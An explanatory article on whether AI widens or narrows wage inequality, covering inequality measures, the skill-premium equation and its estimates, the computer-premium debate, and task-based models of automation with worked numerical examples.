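# Does AI widen or narrow wage inequality? Effects across the earnings distribution and the comparison with the skill premium

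## What wage inequality is and how it is measured

Wage inequality is the unevenness of pay among employees. In the United States it has grown greatly since the late 1970s, and many economists attribute part of the increase to computers, which seemed to raise the pay of university graduates faster than that of other workers. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed the debate, especially since late 2022, when ChatGPT gave the public a program that could write competent text and computer code. Well-paid people do much of the work that such programs can do. Some economists therefore expect AI to hold back pay at the top, or to help less able and less experienced workers catch up. Others expect it to make the best-paid people even more productive and so widen the gap again.

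Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Inequality has several standard measures, and the same change in wages can raise one and lower another.

### Percentiles, ratios and log points

If a country's workers are ranked from lowest paid to highest, 10% earn less than the wage at the 10th percentile, half earn less than the wage at the 50th (the median), and 90% earn less than the wage at the 90th. Percentiles are also called quantiles. In the third quarter of 2026, these three wages for American full-time employees were $634, $1,232 and $2,919 a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* (2026). The figures come from a household survey, described in the Bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), in which respondents report their pay before tax, including the overtime, commissions and tips they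 usually receive. The earnings data exclude the self-employed.

The most common measures of wage inequality are ratios between percentiles of the wage distribution. The 90/10 ratio divides the wage at the 90th percentile by the wage at the 10th, and for American full-time employees it is 4.6. The 90/50 ratio (2.4) covers the upper half of the distribution and the 50/10 ratio (1.9) the lower half. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the same three ratios for its members in *Gross earnings*, where they appear as ratios of the ninth, fifth and first deciles.

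Economists usually express wage changes in log points. One log point is a difference of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of the wage. For small changes, log points nearly equal percentages, so a 2% rise is 1.98 log points. For large changes the two differ more, and log points are more convenient because equal rises and falls cancel out. A wage that rises by 25% and then falls by 20% returns to its starting level, and in log points it rises by 22.3 and falls by 22.3. Log gaps can also be added together. The American 90/10 ratio of 4.6 is a gap of 152.7 log points, of which 86.3 are above the median and 66.4 below it.

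### Ten wages and three changes

Suppose an economy has ten workers, with hourly wages of $10, $12, $14, $16, $20, $24, $28, $34, $40 and $62. With so few workers, we can treat the lowest wage ($10) as the 10th percentile, the fifth ($20) as the median and the ninth ($40) as the 90th percentile. The 90/10 ratio is then 4, and the 90/50 and 50/10 ratios are both 2.

The Gini coefficient uses all ten wages, whereas those ratios use only three. If two workers are picked at random, and the same one can be picked twice, the average difference between their wages is $16.08. Half of that, divided by the mean wage of $26, is the Gini coefficient, 0.309. It would be 0 if everyone earned the same and close to 1 if one person in a large population earned everything. *Inequality measures and their decompositions*, a World Bank technical note, gives an equivalent definition based on the Lorenz curve,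 which shows the share of all pay that goes to the lowest-paid 10% of workers, the lowest-paid 20%, and so on up to everyone. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the straight line that equal pay would produce.

These wages could rise by $5 an hour for everyone, by 20% for everyone, or by $5 an hour for only the four workers in the middle (those on $16, $20, $24 and $28).

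| | Start | $5 more for all | 20% more for all | $5 more for the middle four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 ratio | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90/50 ratio | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 50/10 ratio | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.309 | 0.259 | 0.309 | 0.287 |
| 90th minus 10th percentile | $30 | $30 | $36 | $30 |

Equal cash gains reduce every proportional measure of inequality, since $5 is a 50% raise for a worker on $10 and only an 8% raise for a worker on $62. The cash gap stays at $30. Equal percentage gains leave the ratios and the Gini coefficient unchanged but widen the cash gap to $36. People who measure inequality by the cash gap would call that an increase, while labour economists, who mostly work in proportions, would call it no change.

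The raise for the middle four moves the measures in different directions. The 90/10 ratio does not change, the upper half of the distribution narrows, the lower half widens, and the Gini coefficient falls. The best-paid worker's share of all pay drops from 23.8% to 22.1%, but the share of the three lowest-paid workers also drops, from 13.8% to 12.9%. An index that puts enough weight on the bottom of the distribution would therefore rise. The IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality*, a survey of the field, warns that summary measures can give different pictures of how inequality has moved over time.

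Percentile ratios also miss changes at the very top. If the worker on $62 moved to $100 and nobody else's pay changed, the Gini coefficient would rise to 0.385 and all three ratios would stay the same. UN DESA, the United Nations' economic and social department, notes that ratios are simple and need little data but carry less information than the indices. The ratios remain in use partly because the data at the top are poor. The American survey does not measure very high pay accurately, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*. The institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, used Social Security records instead and found that wages of the top 1% rose 182% between 1979 and 2023, about three times as fast as wages at the 90th percentile.

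The institute's figures for hourly wages also show the 90/10 ratio and the cash gap moving in opposite directions. Between 2019 and 2025, after inflation, the 10th-percentile wage rose 15.0% and the 90th-percentile wage rose 7.4%. The ratio therefore fell from about 4.7 to 4.4, while the gap between the two wages grew from roughly $47 an hour to $50.

Over a longer period, inequality has changed differently in the two halves of the distribution. Wages at the 10th percentile were 15.7% lower in 1989 than in 1979 while the median had barely moved, so the gap between them widened by about 17 log points. By 2025 the gap was almost back to its 1979 level, with wages up 28.6% since 1979 at the 10th percentile and 30.0% at the median. Wages at the 90th percentile rose 64.1% over the same period. Nearly all of the rise in the American 90/10 ratio between 1979 and 2025 therefore came from the 90/50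 ratio. The 90/10 ratio alone doesn't show which half of the distribution widened.

All of these measures cover only people who have jobs, so they can change even when nobody's pay does. Economists call this a composition effect. If the workers earning $10 and $12 lost their jobs, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.309 to 0.264, even though the other eight wages stayed the same. A similar effect appeared in early 2020, when the number of full-time employees in the United States fell from 116.9 million to 104.3 million in one quarter. Their seasonally adjusted median weekly pay rose from $951 to $1,008 because the jobs lost in the pandemic were disproportionately low-paid. If AI destroyed badly paid jobs, measured wage inequality could also fall.

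### Between groups and within them

Much of the debate about technology and wages concerns the skill premium, the pay of more-skilled workers relative to less-skilled ones. Researchers usually measure it as the pay of graduates relative to non-graduates, and the leading theory is that computers raised demand for graduates. Because the skill premium measures inequality between groups, it does not show how much pay varies among graduates.

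In the United States, weekly pay is about as unequal among full-time workers with a degree as among full-time workers overall. In the third quarter of 2026, the median full-time worker aged 25 or over with at least a bachelor's degree earned $1,752 a week, and the median high-school graduate who had not been to college earned $993, a premium of 76%. The 90/10 ratio was 4.54 among the degree holders, 3.3 among the high-school graduates and 4.55 among all full-time workers aged 25 and over. One in ten degree holders earned less than $854, well below the median for high-school graduates, and one in ten high-school graduates earned more than $1,941, well above the median for degree holders. Janet Gornick and co-authors compare the United States with other OECD countries and trace its unusually high inequality to wide gaps within almost every demographic group. They find nothing unusual in the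 mix of groups or in the groups' average incomes.

The two kinds of inequality can move in opposite directions. In this example, five of the ten workers are graduates, and the workers' wages change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' wages | $16, $24, $28, $40, $62 | $14, $20, $26, $40, $70 |
| Other workers' wages | $10, $12, $14, $20, $34 | $10, $12, $14, $26, $48 |
| Graduates' mean wage ÷ others' mean wage | 1.89 | 1.55 |
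| Theil index, between groups | 0.048 | 0.023 |
| Theil index, within groups | 0.105 | 0.169 |
| Theil index, total | 0.153 | 0.192 |

The Theil index, like the Gini coefficient, is zero when all wages are equal and rises with inequality. It is calculated by dividing each wage by the mean wage, multiplying the result by its own logarithm, and averaging over all workers. Its advantage is that it splits exactly into inequality between groups, such as graduates and other workers, and inequality within them. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every worker earned their group's average wage. The within-group part is the average inequality inside the groups, weighted by each group's share of total pay.

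In the table, the skill premium falls from 89% to 55% and the between-group part of the index halves. The total index still rises by a quarter, and the 90/10 ratio goes from 4.0 to 4.8, because the best-paid workers in each group pull further ahead of the others in it.

Wage inequality also exists both between and within occupations. American managers and professionals had median earnings of $1,671 a week in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $811 for service workers. AI might narrow the pay gap between lawyers and clerks while widening the gap between lawyers who use it well and those who do not. Many studies of AI and pay compare occupations by their exposure, meaning how far AI could do or assist their tasks. This method can detect a change in the gap between lawyers and clerks, but not in the gaps among lawyers.

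### Wages, income and wealth

Household income is much more unequal than wages. It combines the earnings of everyone in the household with interest, dividends, rent, pensions and government benefits. American households at the top tenth had cash incomes a bit more than 13 times those at the bottom tenth in 2025, up from 12.7 times the year before, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, 2026). This ratio is higher than the wage ratio of 4.6 partly because many households at the bottom have nobody with a full-time job.

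Wealth, which is what people own minus what they owe, is even more concentrated. The richest 1% of American households held 31.7% of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, according to CBS News. The poorest 50% by wealth held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series.

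A technology can therefore narrow wage inequality while widening income inequality. In the ten-wage economy, suppose AI takes over some of the top earner's work and their hourly wage falls from $62 to $56. Suppose the top earner also owns shares in the firms that save money this way, and collects an extra $10 in dividends for every hour worked. The Gini coefficient of wages falls from 0.309 to 0.295, but the Gini coefficient of wages and dividends together rises to 0.318.

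*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, models how AI affects inequality in the British economy. About 60% of workers near the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% near the 10th. In the model, AI takes over tasks in those jobs, which lowers pay at the top, while higher productivity raises pay lower down. AI also increases the demand for capital, and because supply does not fully keep up, the return on capital rises. High earners own most of the capital, so they gain most from the higher return. Overall, the model's wage Gini coefficient falls by 1.73 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and its wealth Gini coefficient rises by 7.18 points.

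In making these projections, Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will shift income from labour to capital by as much between 2014 and 2048 as automation did between 1980 and 2014, and that workers exposed to AI will lose tasks to it. When they also let AI make some exposed workers more productive, the fall in the wage Gini coefficient shrinks to 0.22 points, but the large rise in wealth inequality remains.

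Hoffmann, Lee and Lemieux (2020), in *Growing Income Inequality in the United States and Other Advanced Economies*, found that capital income had grown fastest, relative to pay, among people with high earnings, and that this had added modestly to income inequality. Most of the growth in income inequality in recent decades came from earnings, which is some reason to keep studying wages and not only capital income.

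### When AI widens wage inequality

AI widens wage inequality if it raises wages at high percentiles by a larger percentage than wages at low ones, compared with a world without AI. Suppose that without AI the 10th percentile wage would be $10 an hour and the 90th $40, and that with AI they are $11 and $42. The 90th percentile gains twice as many dollars, but its wage rises 5% while the 10th percentile's rises 10%. The 90/10 ratio is therefore 3.8 instead of 4, so AI has narrowed wage inequality. AI would also narrow it by cutting wages 2% at the bottom and 5% at the top, even though both groups would earn less. The definition applies separately to the 90/50 and 50/10 ratios, and AI could widen one and narrow the other.

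AI's effect on wage inequality is the difference between actual inequality and what inequality would have been without AI. Changes over time don't isolate this effect, because other factors also change wages. The American 90/10 ratio fell between 2019 and 2025, but the Economic Policy Institute attributes the fall to the rapid recovery from the pandemic recession, when employers were rushing to rehire and low-paid workers could bargain for higher wages. In 2025, as hiring slowed, the 10th-percentile wage fell by 0.3% after inflation while the 90th rose by 0.4%. Even if AI had been adding to inequality throughout, the ratio could still have fallen, but by less than it would have without AI. Researchers can't observe the American labour market of 2025 without AI, so they approximate it using either workers and places that AI has affected less or a model.

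## Skill-biased change and the skill premium

The best-known model of technology and pay treats the skill premium as a price set by supply and demand. Technology raises employers' demand for graduates, and universities raise the supply. The premium rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster. Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch economist, described this in the 1970s as a race between technology and education.

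Skill-biased technical change is new technology that leads employers to want more skilled workers, relative to less skilled ones, at any given level of relative pay. The idea caught on because it can explain why US college graduates' pay rose a good deal relative to that of high-school graduates even as college graduates became more common. Their share of the full-time-equivalent workforce grew from about 10.6% in 1960 to more than 30% in 2005, according to *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2008). Greater supply would usually lower their relative pay, so demand for them must have grown even faster than supply. Many economists attribute this growth in demand to skill-biased technical change.

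### The skill-premium equation

Suppose an economy produces output Y with H hours of work by graduates and L hours by everyone else. AH and AL measure how productive an hour of each kind of work is. Economists usually combine the two with this production function:

Y = [(AH·H)^ρ + (AL·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

ρ determines how easily employers can replace one kind of labour with the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is more convenient to work with. It is the percentage by which employers cut the ratio of graduates to other workers when graduates' relative pay rises by 1%. If σ is close to zero, employers need the two groups in nearly fixed proportions, and if it is very large, they can easily replace one group with the other.

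Employers who compete for workers keep hiring graduates until the last hour adds only as much to output as it costs. The graduate wage, wH, therefore equals the extra output from one more hour of graduate work, and the other workers' wage, wL, equals the extra output from one more hour of theirs. Differentiating Y gives both:

wH = Y^(1−ρ) · AH^ρ · H^(ρ−1)

wL = Y^(1−ρ) · AL^ρ · L^(ρ−1)

Dividing the first line by the second removes Y. Taking logarithms and writing ρ as (σ−1)/σ then gives the skill-premium equation:

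ln(wH/wL) = ((σ−1)/σ) ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) ln(H/L)

The left side is the log of the skill premium. The first term on the right is the effect of technology, and the second is the effect of supply.

With σ = 1.4, the two coefficients are 0.286 and 0.714. If a technology makes graduates 10 log points more productive relative to other workers, the premium rises by about 2.9 log points. If the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 log points, the premium falls by about 7.1 log points. The current American premium of 76% would rise to about 81% with the productivity gain alone, or fall to about 64% with the extra supply alone.

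The productivity gain raises graduates' relative pay by only 2.9 log points because two effects partly offset each other. Each graduate hour now does 10 log points more work, which would raise their relative pay by 10 log points if the price of that work did not change. But the supply of graduate work also rises by 10 log points, as if there were more graduates, and this lowers its price by 7.1 log points.

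The equation does not assume that new technology helps graduates more than other workers. If AI made non-graduates 10 log points more productive and did nothing for graduates, AH/AL would fall and the premium would drop by 2.9 log points. The premium would drop by the same amount if AI raised graduates' productivity by 5 log points and other workers' by 15. Graduates' wages can still rise when the premium falls. If non-graduates earn half of all pay and only their productivity rises, by 10 log points, their wage goes up by about 6.4 log points and the graduate wage by about 3.6, because graduates gain from working alongside more productive colleagues.

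These predictions depend on σ being greater than 1. If it were less than 1, they would reverse. Raising the productivity of less-skilled workers, for example, would make their work so plentiful that its price fell by more than their productivity rose, and the premium would widen. The equation also has a single wage for all graduates, so it can't represent AI that helps weaker lawyers catch up with stronger ones.

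### Estimating σ

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, made the equation a standard tool by showing how well it fitted American pay. They used 25 years of the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind American employment statistics, covering about 1.4 million workers. They sorted these workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and years of experience. They measured the price of each group's labour by the weekly pay of its full-time workers, and the quantity by the hours of everyone in the group who had worked at all.

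The equation has only two kinds of worker, so Katz and Murphy had to divide people with some college but no degree between them. They counted each such person as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate, based on how closely the group's pay had followed the pay of each. By this measure, the relative supply of college workers grew by about 4.5 log points a year. The premium rose by about 9 log points between 1963 and 1971, fell by about 11 in the 1970s and rose by about 12 between 1979 and 1987. This is the pattern the race predicts, because supply grew faster than usual in the 1970s and more slowly than usual before and after.

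Nobody can observe AH/AL directly, so Katz and Murphy assumed that demand for graduates grew at a steady rate, and regressed the log premium on a time trend and the log of relative supply. The coefficient on supply was −0.709, with a standard error of 0.150. Since this coefficient equals −1/σ, it implies that σ is about 1.41. In a typical year, the demand trend raised the premium by 3.3 log points and supply growth of 4.5 log points lowered it by 3.2, so it barely moved. If supply growth slowed to 3 log points, the premium would rise by 1.2 log points a year.

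Katz and Murphy were sceptical of their well-known estimate, which relied on only 25 annual observations, each much like the one before. So they also assumed different values for σ and calculated how demand must have moved to produce the observed pay. If σ is between 0.5 and 1, demand grew fairly steadily, but if it is higher, demand must have slowed in the 1970s and then accelerated sharply in the 1980s. The pay data alone can't settle which happened. Katz and Murphy also measured how far employment had shifted towards industries and occupations that use many graduates, and this shift explained only about a third of the growth in demand that the model required. International trade contributed little before the large deficits of the 1980s. Katz and Murphy concluded that most of the growth in demand came from within industries and was probably technological.

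The time trend is also hard to interpret. Read literally, a trend of 3.3 log points a year with σ at 1.41 means that graduates' productivity relative to other workers grew by about 11 log points a year, and so tripled every decade. That is hard to believe of individual workers. Autor and colleagues use a production function with an extra term for the share of work activities that goes to graduates, which can grow without any worker becoming more productive. The trend is best understood as the combined effect of everything that shifted demand towards graduates, with technology the most likely main cause.

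When Autor and colleagues repeated the regression for the same years, with slightly different data processing, they got a σ of 1.57. Extending the regression to 2005 gives 1.62 if the demand trend is allowed to slow after 1992. If the trend has to stay constant, the supply coefficient shrinks to −0.411 and σ is about 2.4. The estimate of σ therefore depends heavily on the assumption about demand, and so does any forecast of what AI would do to the premium.

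| σ | Effect on the premium of a 10-log-point gain in graduates' relative productivity | Effect on the premium of a 10-log-point rise in graduates' relative supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10.0 | −20.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| 1.4 | +2.9 | −7.1 |
| 1.6 | +3.8 | −6.3 |
| 2.4 | +5.8 | −4.2 |
| 4.0 | +7.5 | −2.5 |

All effects are in log points. A technology that favours non-graduates by 10 log points has the effect in the middle column with its sign reversed.

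The race also fits a longer history. Goldin and Katz (2007) tracked American pay gaps from 1890 to 2005 in *The Race between Education and Technology*, which became a chapter of their 2008 book of the same name. Graduates earned an exceptionally large premium early in the twentieth century. From about 1910, high schools spread across the country, the supply of educated workers outgrew demand, and pay gaps narrowed in stages until around 1980. Growth in the supply of college workers then slowed, and by 2005 the college premium was back at its 1915 level. Goldin and Katz conclude that skill-biased technical change is at least a century old, and that the premium surged after 1980 in large part because the supply of educated workers grew more slowly. They also attribute some of the changes in pay gaps to institutions, especially in the 1940s and late 1970s. The equation leaves institutions out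 because it assumes that competition alone sets wages.

Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, found that the same framework helps explain rising skill premiums in the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, though it needs additions to explain why recent gains have gone disproportionately to the most educated.

### The dispute over timing

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, objected that wage inequality stabilised in the 1990s even though computers kept improving. If computers had caused the rise in inequality in the 1980s, inequality should have kept rising. They saw that rise as a single episode in the early 1980s and attributed it mostly to non-market forces, above all the fall in the real value of the federal minimum wage. They also argued that the theory of skill-biased change failed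 to explain changes in the pay gaps between men and women and between races, or why the return to a degree had changed so differently for young and older workers.

Between 1973 and 2005, the real value of the minimum wage alone accounted for 71% of the year-to-year variation in the log 90/10 gap in hourly wages.

Autor, Katz and Kearney replied that the minimum-wage explanation fits only the lower half of the distribution. The 50/10 gap more or less stopped growing after 1987, as one would expect after a one-off event. But among men the 90/50 gap kept rising by about one log point a year from 1980 to 2005, and that rise accounts for about 80% of the growth in the 90/10 gap. A lower minimum wage can hold down pay at the 10th percentile, but it can't plausibly raise pay at the 90th percentile relative to the median.

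Autor and colleagues found that a minimum wage one log point higher went with a 50/10 gap 0.26 log points smaller and a 90/50 gap 0.48 log points smaller. The link was stronger in the upper half of the distribution, which the minimum wage doesn't reach, so much of it is probably coincidence or perhaps politics. The same labour market changes may have widened inequality and made politicians less willing to raise the minimum. Autor and colleagues still accept that the falling minimum wage helped to widen the gap in the lower half in the 1980s, particularly among women.

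They also offered an explanation for why the college premium rose more for younger workers. From 1980 to 2005 it rose by 29.9 log points for workers with under ten years' experience and by 23.0 for those with 20 to 29 years, a difference of 6.9. Meanwhile, the relative supply of graduates grew 26.7 log points less among the younger workers. If employers can't freely swap a young graduate for an experienced one, each group's premium depends partly on its own supply of graduates. The estimated effect of that supply implies a difference of 7.5 log points, slightly more than the actual difference.

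Part of the objection holds for the 1990s, though. When Autor and colleagues fitted Katz and Murphy's equation to the years up to 1987, it forecast the premium well until 1992 and then forecast too large a rise. To fit the later years, trend growth in the relative demand for graduates has to slow from about 2.6 log points a year to about 1.8, just as businesses were investing heavily in computers. Low unemployment and changes in the minimum wage explain only some of the slowdown. This contradicts the simple account in which more computers mean more demand for graduates, but it is consistent with a race between education and technology whose pace varies.

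The equation also fits pay among graduates poorly. Treating everyone with a degree as the same kind of labour implies that the ratio between a lawyer's pay and that of someone with only a bachelor's degree should stay roughly constant. It did until 1987, but between 1988 and 2005 the pay of men with postgraduate degrees rose by 14.2 log points more than that of men with only a bachelor's degree. Autor and colleagues suggest an explanation based on tasks, in which computers helped people in analytical jobs and replaced routine work in the middle of the distribution.

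A 2025 Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study, cited by FII Institute (2026), a Saudi foundation, finds that the skill premium has been largely flat since the early 2000s, partly because demand for graduates slowed and partly because employers can now replace them more easily with non-graduates. Easier replacement corresponds to a higher σ in the equation.

In Katz and Murphy's data, sex, schooling and experience account for only about a third of the pay differences between workers, so the equation doesn't explain most wage inequality. In the 1970s, the skill premium fell sharply while overall inequality held steady or rose slightly.

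### Computers and pencils

All this evidence on computers is indirect because it depends on inferring the effect of technology from a trend that no one has measured. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, looked for a direct effect by comparing the earnings of people who used a computer at work with those of similar people who didn't. The paper, published in a journal in 1993, used Current Population Survey questions about computer use from October 1984 and October 1989. Over those five years the share of workers who used a computer rose from 24.6% to 37.4%.

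In 1989 computer users earned 38.4% more an hour than non-users, in large part because they had more schooling and differed in other ways that affect pay. When Krueger compared workers with the same education, experience, sex, union membership and other characteristics, the premium fell to 20.6%. It was 17.6% when he also compared people within the same broad occupation, and 11.4% with much finer categories of occupation and industry. Krueger's overall estimate of the premium was 10 to 15%.

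Krueger tested in several ways whether employers had simply given computers to their best workers. If the wage premium for computer use reflected the kind of person who uses computers, people who used one only at home should have earned nearly as much extra as people who used one only at work. In 1989, the home users earned 7 log points more than people who used no computer, and the users at work earned 17.7 more. He also looked at a single job and found that secretaries who used computers earned about 9% more than other secretaries. Temporary employment agencies he telephoned reported typical pay of $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for one identical in other respects. The premium also didn't shrink between 1984 and 1989, though it should have if the first people to get computers had been exceptional and later users more ordinary.

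Krueger then connected the computer premium to the skill premium. Each extra year of schooling was associated with 7.6 log points more pay in 1984 and 8.6 in 1989. Among workers with the same computer use, the return rose from 6.9 to 7.5, an increase of 0.6 instead of 1.0. Graduates were much more likely to use computers, and the gap was growing, so he concluded that computers could explain a third to a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s.

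DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, ran the same kind of comparison on three large German surveys and found a computer premium very close to the American one. They also found large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens and pencils at work.

Almost all German adults can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. Pencil users earn more because people who write at work tend to have better-paid jobs, and perhaps abilities that the surveys don't record. The statistical method can't distinguish these differences from a real return to using the tool, so the computer premium could have the same source as the pencil premium. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later study from the Levy Economics Institute, also questioned the size of the effect, because Krueger's premium is worth about as much as two extra years of schooling,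 a large return for learning to use a word processor.

The pencil result greatly weakens Krueger's evidence, but it doesn't show that computers had no effect on pay. His telephone survey and his comparisons between secretaries are harder to dismiss on the same grounds. Computers may also have raised demand for graduates as a group, including those who didn't use one. The industries that computerised fastest shifted towards more educated workers, according to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a summary of research by Autor, Katz and Krueger. Krueger also pointed out that a secretary's computer might affect the boss's pay, and a comparison of users with non-users would count the boss as a non-user.

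The same problem affects any comparison of pay between people who use AI and people who don't. Suppose AI has no effect on pay. A firm has 100 workers on $40 an hour, half of whom use AI, and 100 on $20, of whom 10 use it. The users earn $36.67 on average and the non-users $27.14, a premium of 35%. Adjusting for education and occupation removes only the part of this gap that those categories capture, and the rest still looks like an effect of AI.

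Better evidence would come from following the same people before and after they start using AI and comparing them with similar people who don't, or from giving some workers access at random. Researchers limited to a single survey can at least follow DiNardo and Pischke by checking whether workers who use a tool that can't affect pay, such as a video-call program everyone knows how to use, also earn a premium.

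Even a genuine user premium would not show whether AI widens or narrows wage inequality, because that depends on whether the users are mostly well paid or badly paid. The premium may also misstate the size of AI's effect on pay. Suppose lawyers who use AI handle more cases, and the extra competition lowers fees for everyone. The gap between users and non-users would then partly reflect losses among the non-users. If instead a law firm paid all its lawyers on one scale and shared the gains from AI among them, a survey would find no user premium even though AI had raised their pay.

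## Task-based change

The skill-premium equation contains a single relative wage, that of graduates compared with everyone else. If technology raises it, pay should grow fastest at the top of the distribution, where graduates are most common, more slowly in the middle and slowest at the bottom. American pay roughly followed this pattern in the early 1980s, but after 1987 workers in the middle kept falling behind those at the top and mostly stopped pulling away from those at the bottom.

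Employment changed in a similar way. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports that many medium-skilled workers, mostly in routine jobs, lost their work from the early 1990s, while demand grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Economists call this polarisation. A model with only two groups of workers cannot represent it because the model has no middle group.

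The two-skill model also cannot easily explain falling pay. In the model, a technology that makes graduates more productive always raises other workers' wages, because they have more graduate work to combine with their own. Yet the real pay of American men without degrees fell in the 1980s, and the declining minimum wage can't be the whole reason, because many of them earned far more than the minimum. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor argued in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011) that a useful model must allow new technology to make some workers worse off.

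### From skills to tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) laid the groundwork for such a model in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* by starting from what a computer can do. At the time, a computer could take over a task only if a programmer could write down the rules for it. They called such tasks routine, and these included a lot of office work, such as bookkeeping and filing, and a lot of repetitive factory work. Nobody could write rules for managing people, solving unfamiliar problems or cleaning hotel rooms. Computers made managers and problem solvers more productive by making information easier to get, but did little to help or replace cleaners.

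Autor, Levy and Murnane used official descriptions of occupations to measure the tasks that Americans did at work between 1960 and 1998. Computerisation was associated with less routine work and more nonroutine cognitive work, even within the same industries, occupations and education groups. They calculated that these shifts could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. The task approach can therefore account for much of what economists had attributed to skill bias. It also explains the weakness in the middle of the earnings distribution, because clerks and machine operators, who did much of the routine work, earned middling wages. Economists call technical change that reduces demand for routine work "routine-biased".

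Acemoglu and Autor turned the idea into a general model. A task is a piece of work that contributes to output, and a skill is a worker's ability to do tasks. In the two-skill equation, they are the same thing, since graduates always do graduate work. Acemoglu and Autor's model has three skill groups and a range of tasks from simple to complex. Employers give each task to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply, so the division of work changes when technology or wages change.

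### Three workers and three tasks

A much smaller model shows how this works. Suppose an economy has three workers and needs a manual, a routine and a complex task, such as cleaning, bookkeeping and management. Its hourly output in dollars is

Y = 100 · M^0.2 · R^0.3 · C^0.5

where M, R and C are the hours of work that go into each task. With this function, manual work always receives 20% of the value of output, routine work 30% and complex work 50%. The low-skilled worker can do only the manual task, the middle worker can do the manual and routine tasks, and the high-skilled worker can do all three. Anyone who can do a task does it equally fast. Each person takes the best-paid task open to them, so each does a different one. Output is $100 and they earn $20, $30 and $50.

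Now suppose a machine can do an hour's worth of routine work for $15, half the middle worker's wage.

| | Start | Displacement | Productivity | Reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled worker | $20.0 | $20.0 | $26.9 | $16.4 |
| Middle worker | $30.0 | $0 | $0 | $16.4 |
| High-skilled worker | $50.0 | $50.0 | $67.3 | $82.0 |
| Spending on machines | $0 | $15.0 | $40.4 | $49.2 |
| Output | $100.0 | $100.0 | $134.6 | $164.1 |

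The displacement effect is the middle worker's loss of the routine task. If the machine does exactly the middle worker's hour of work, output and the other two wages stay the same, and employers save $15.

The productivity effect arises because routine work now costs half as much. Employers buy about 2.7 hours of it instead of one, so output rises. Manual and complex tasks become scarce compared with routine work, which raises the pay of both remaining workers by 35%.

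The reallocation effect arises because the middle worker needs a new job. They could earn $15 an hour by competing with the machine, but cleaning pays slightly more. Two people now do the manual task and split its 20% share of output, so each earns $16.40. The high-skilled worker gains again because more manual work now complements the complex work.

Total pay has risen by 15%, but two of the three workers earn less than before. The middle worker earns 45% less and the high-skilled worker earns 64% more. The low-skilled worker earns 18% less, although no machine can do their job. Employment in the manual task has doubled while its wage has fallen.

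Whether the low-skilled worker loses depends on the price of the machine. If the machine cost $5 an hour, the productivity effect would raise the low-skilled wage to $26.3, and the middle worker would lose only 12%. The low-skilled worker gains if the machine costs less than about $9.45. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker still displaces that worker but adds little to output. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies.

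With augmentation, nobody loses a task. If a tool lets the middle worker do twice as much routine work in an hour, output rises to $123.1 and all three wages rise by 23%. The gain is the same for everyone because employers in this example always spend 30% of output on routine work, however cheap it becomes. If employers could substitute between tasks more easily, with an elasticity of 2 instead of 1, the middle worker would gain 59% and the others 12%. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra routine work would be worth so little that the middle worker would take up some cleaning and earn about $24, less than before the tool.

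Simplification reduces the skill that a task requires. Suppose software lets the middle worker do the complex task as well as the high-skilled worker can, without making anyone faster. The middle worker moves into complex work until it pays no more than routine work, and the middle and high-skilled workers then both earn $41. The high-skilled worker loses 18% even though no machine has taken over any of their work. If software let all three workers do all three tasks, each would earn $35.7. The lowest-paid worker would gain 79% and the middle worker 19%, while the high-skilled worker would lose 29%. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) treats simplification as a separate effect of AI, and in its simulations simplification is the main reason AI narrows wage inequality.

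AI may also automate complex tasks, which computers mostly could not do before. If a machine did complex work for $40 an hour, the high-skilled worker would have to accept $40 to keep the job. The extra complex work would raise the other two wages by 25%.

| | Low-skilled | Middle | High-skilled | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20.0 | $30.0 | $50.0 | 2.5 |
| Routine task automated at $15 | $16.4 | $16.4 | $82.0 | 5.0 |
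| Middle worker augmented | $24.6 | $36.9 | $61.6 | 2.5 |
| Complex task simplified for the middle worker | $20.5 | $41.0 | $41.0 | 2.0 |
| All tasks simplified for everyone | $35.7 | $35.7 | $35.7 | 1.0 |
| Complex task automated at $40 | $25.0 | $37.5 | $40.0 | 1.6 |

The sizes of these effects depend on numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but their directions hold more generally. So knowing that AI can do part of a job isn't enough to predict how the job's pay will change.

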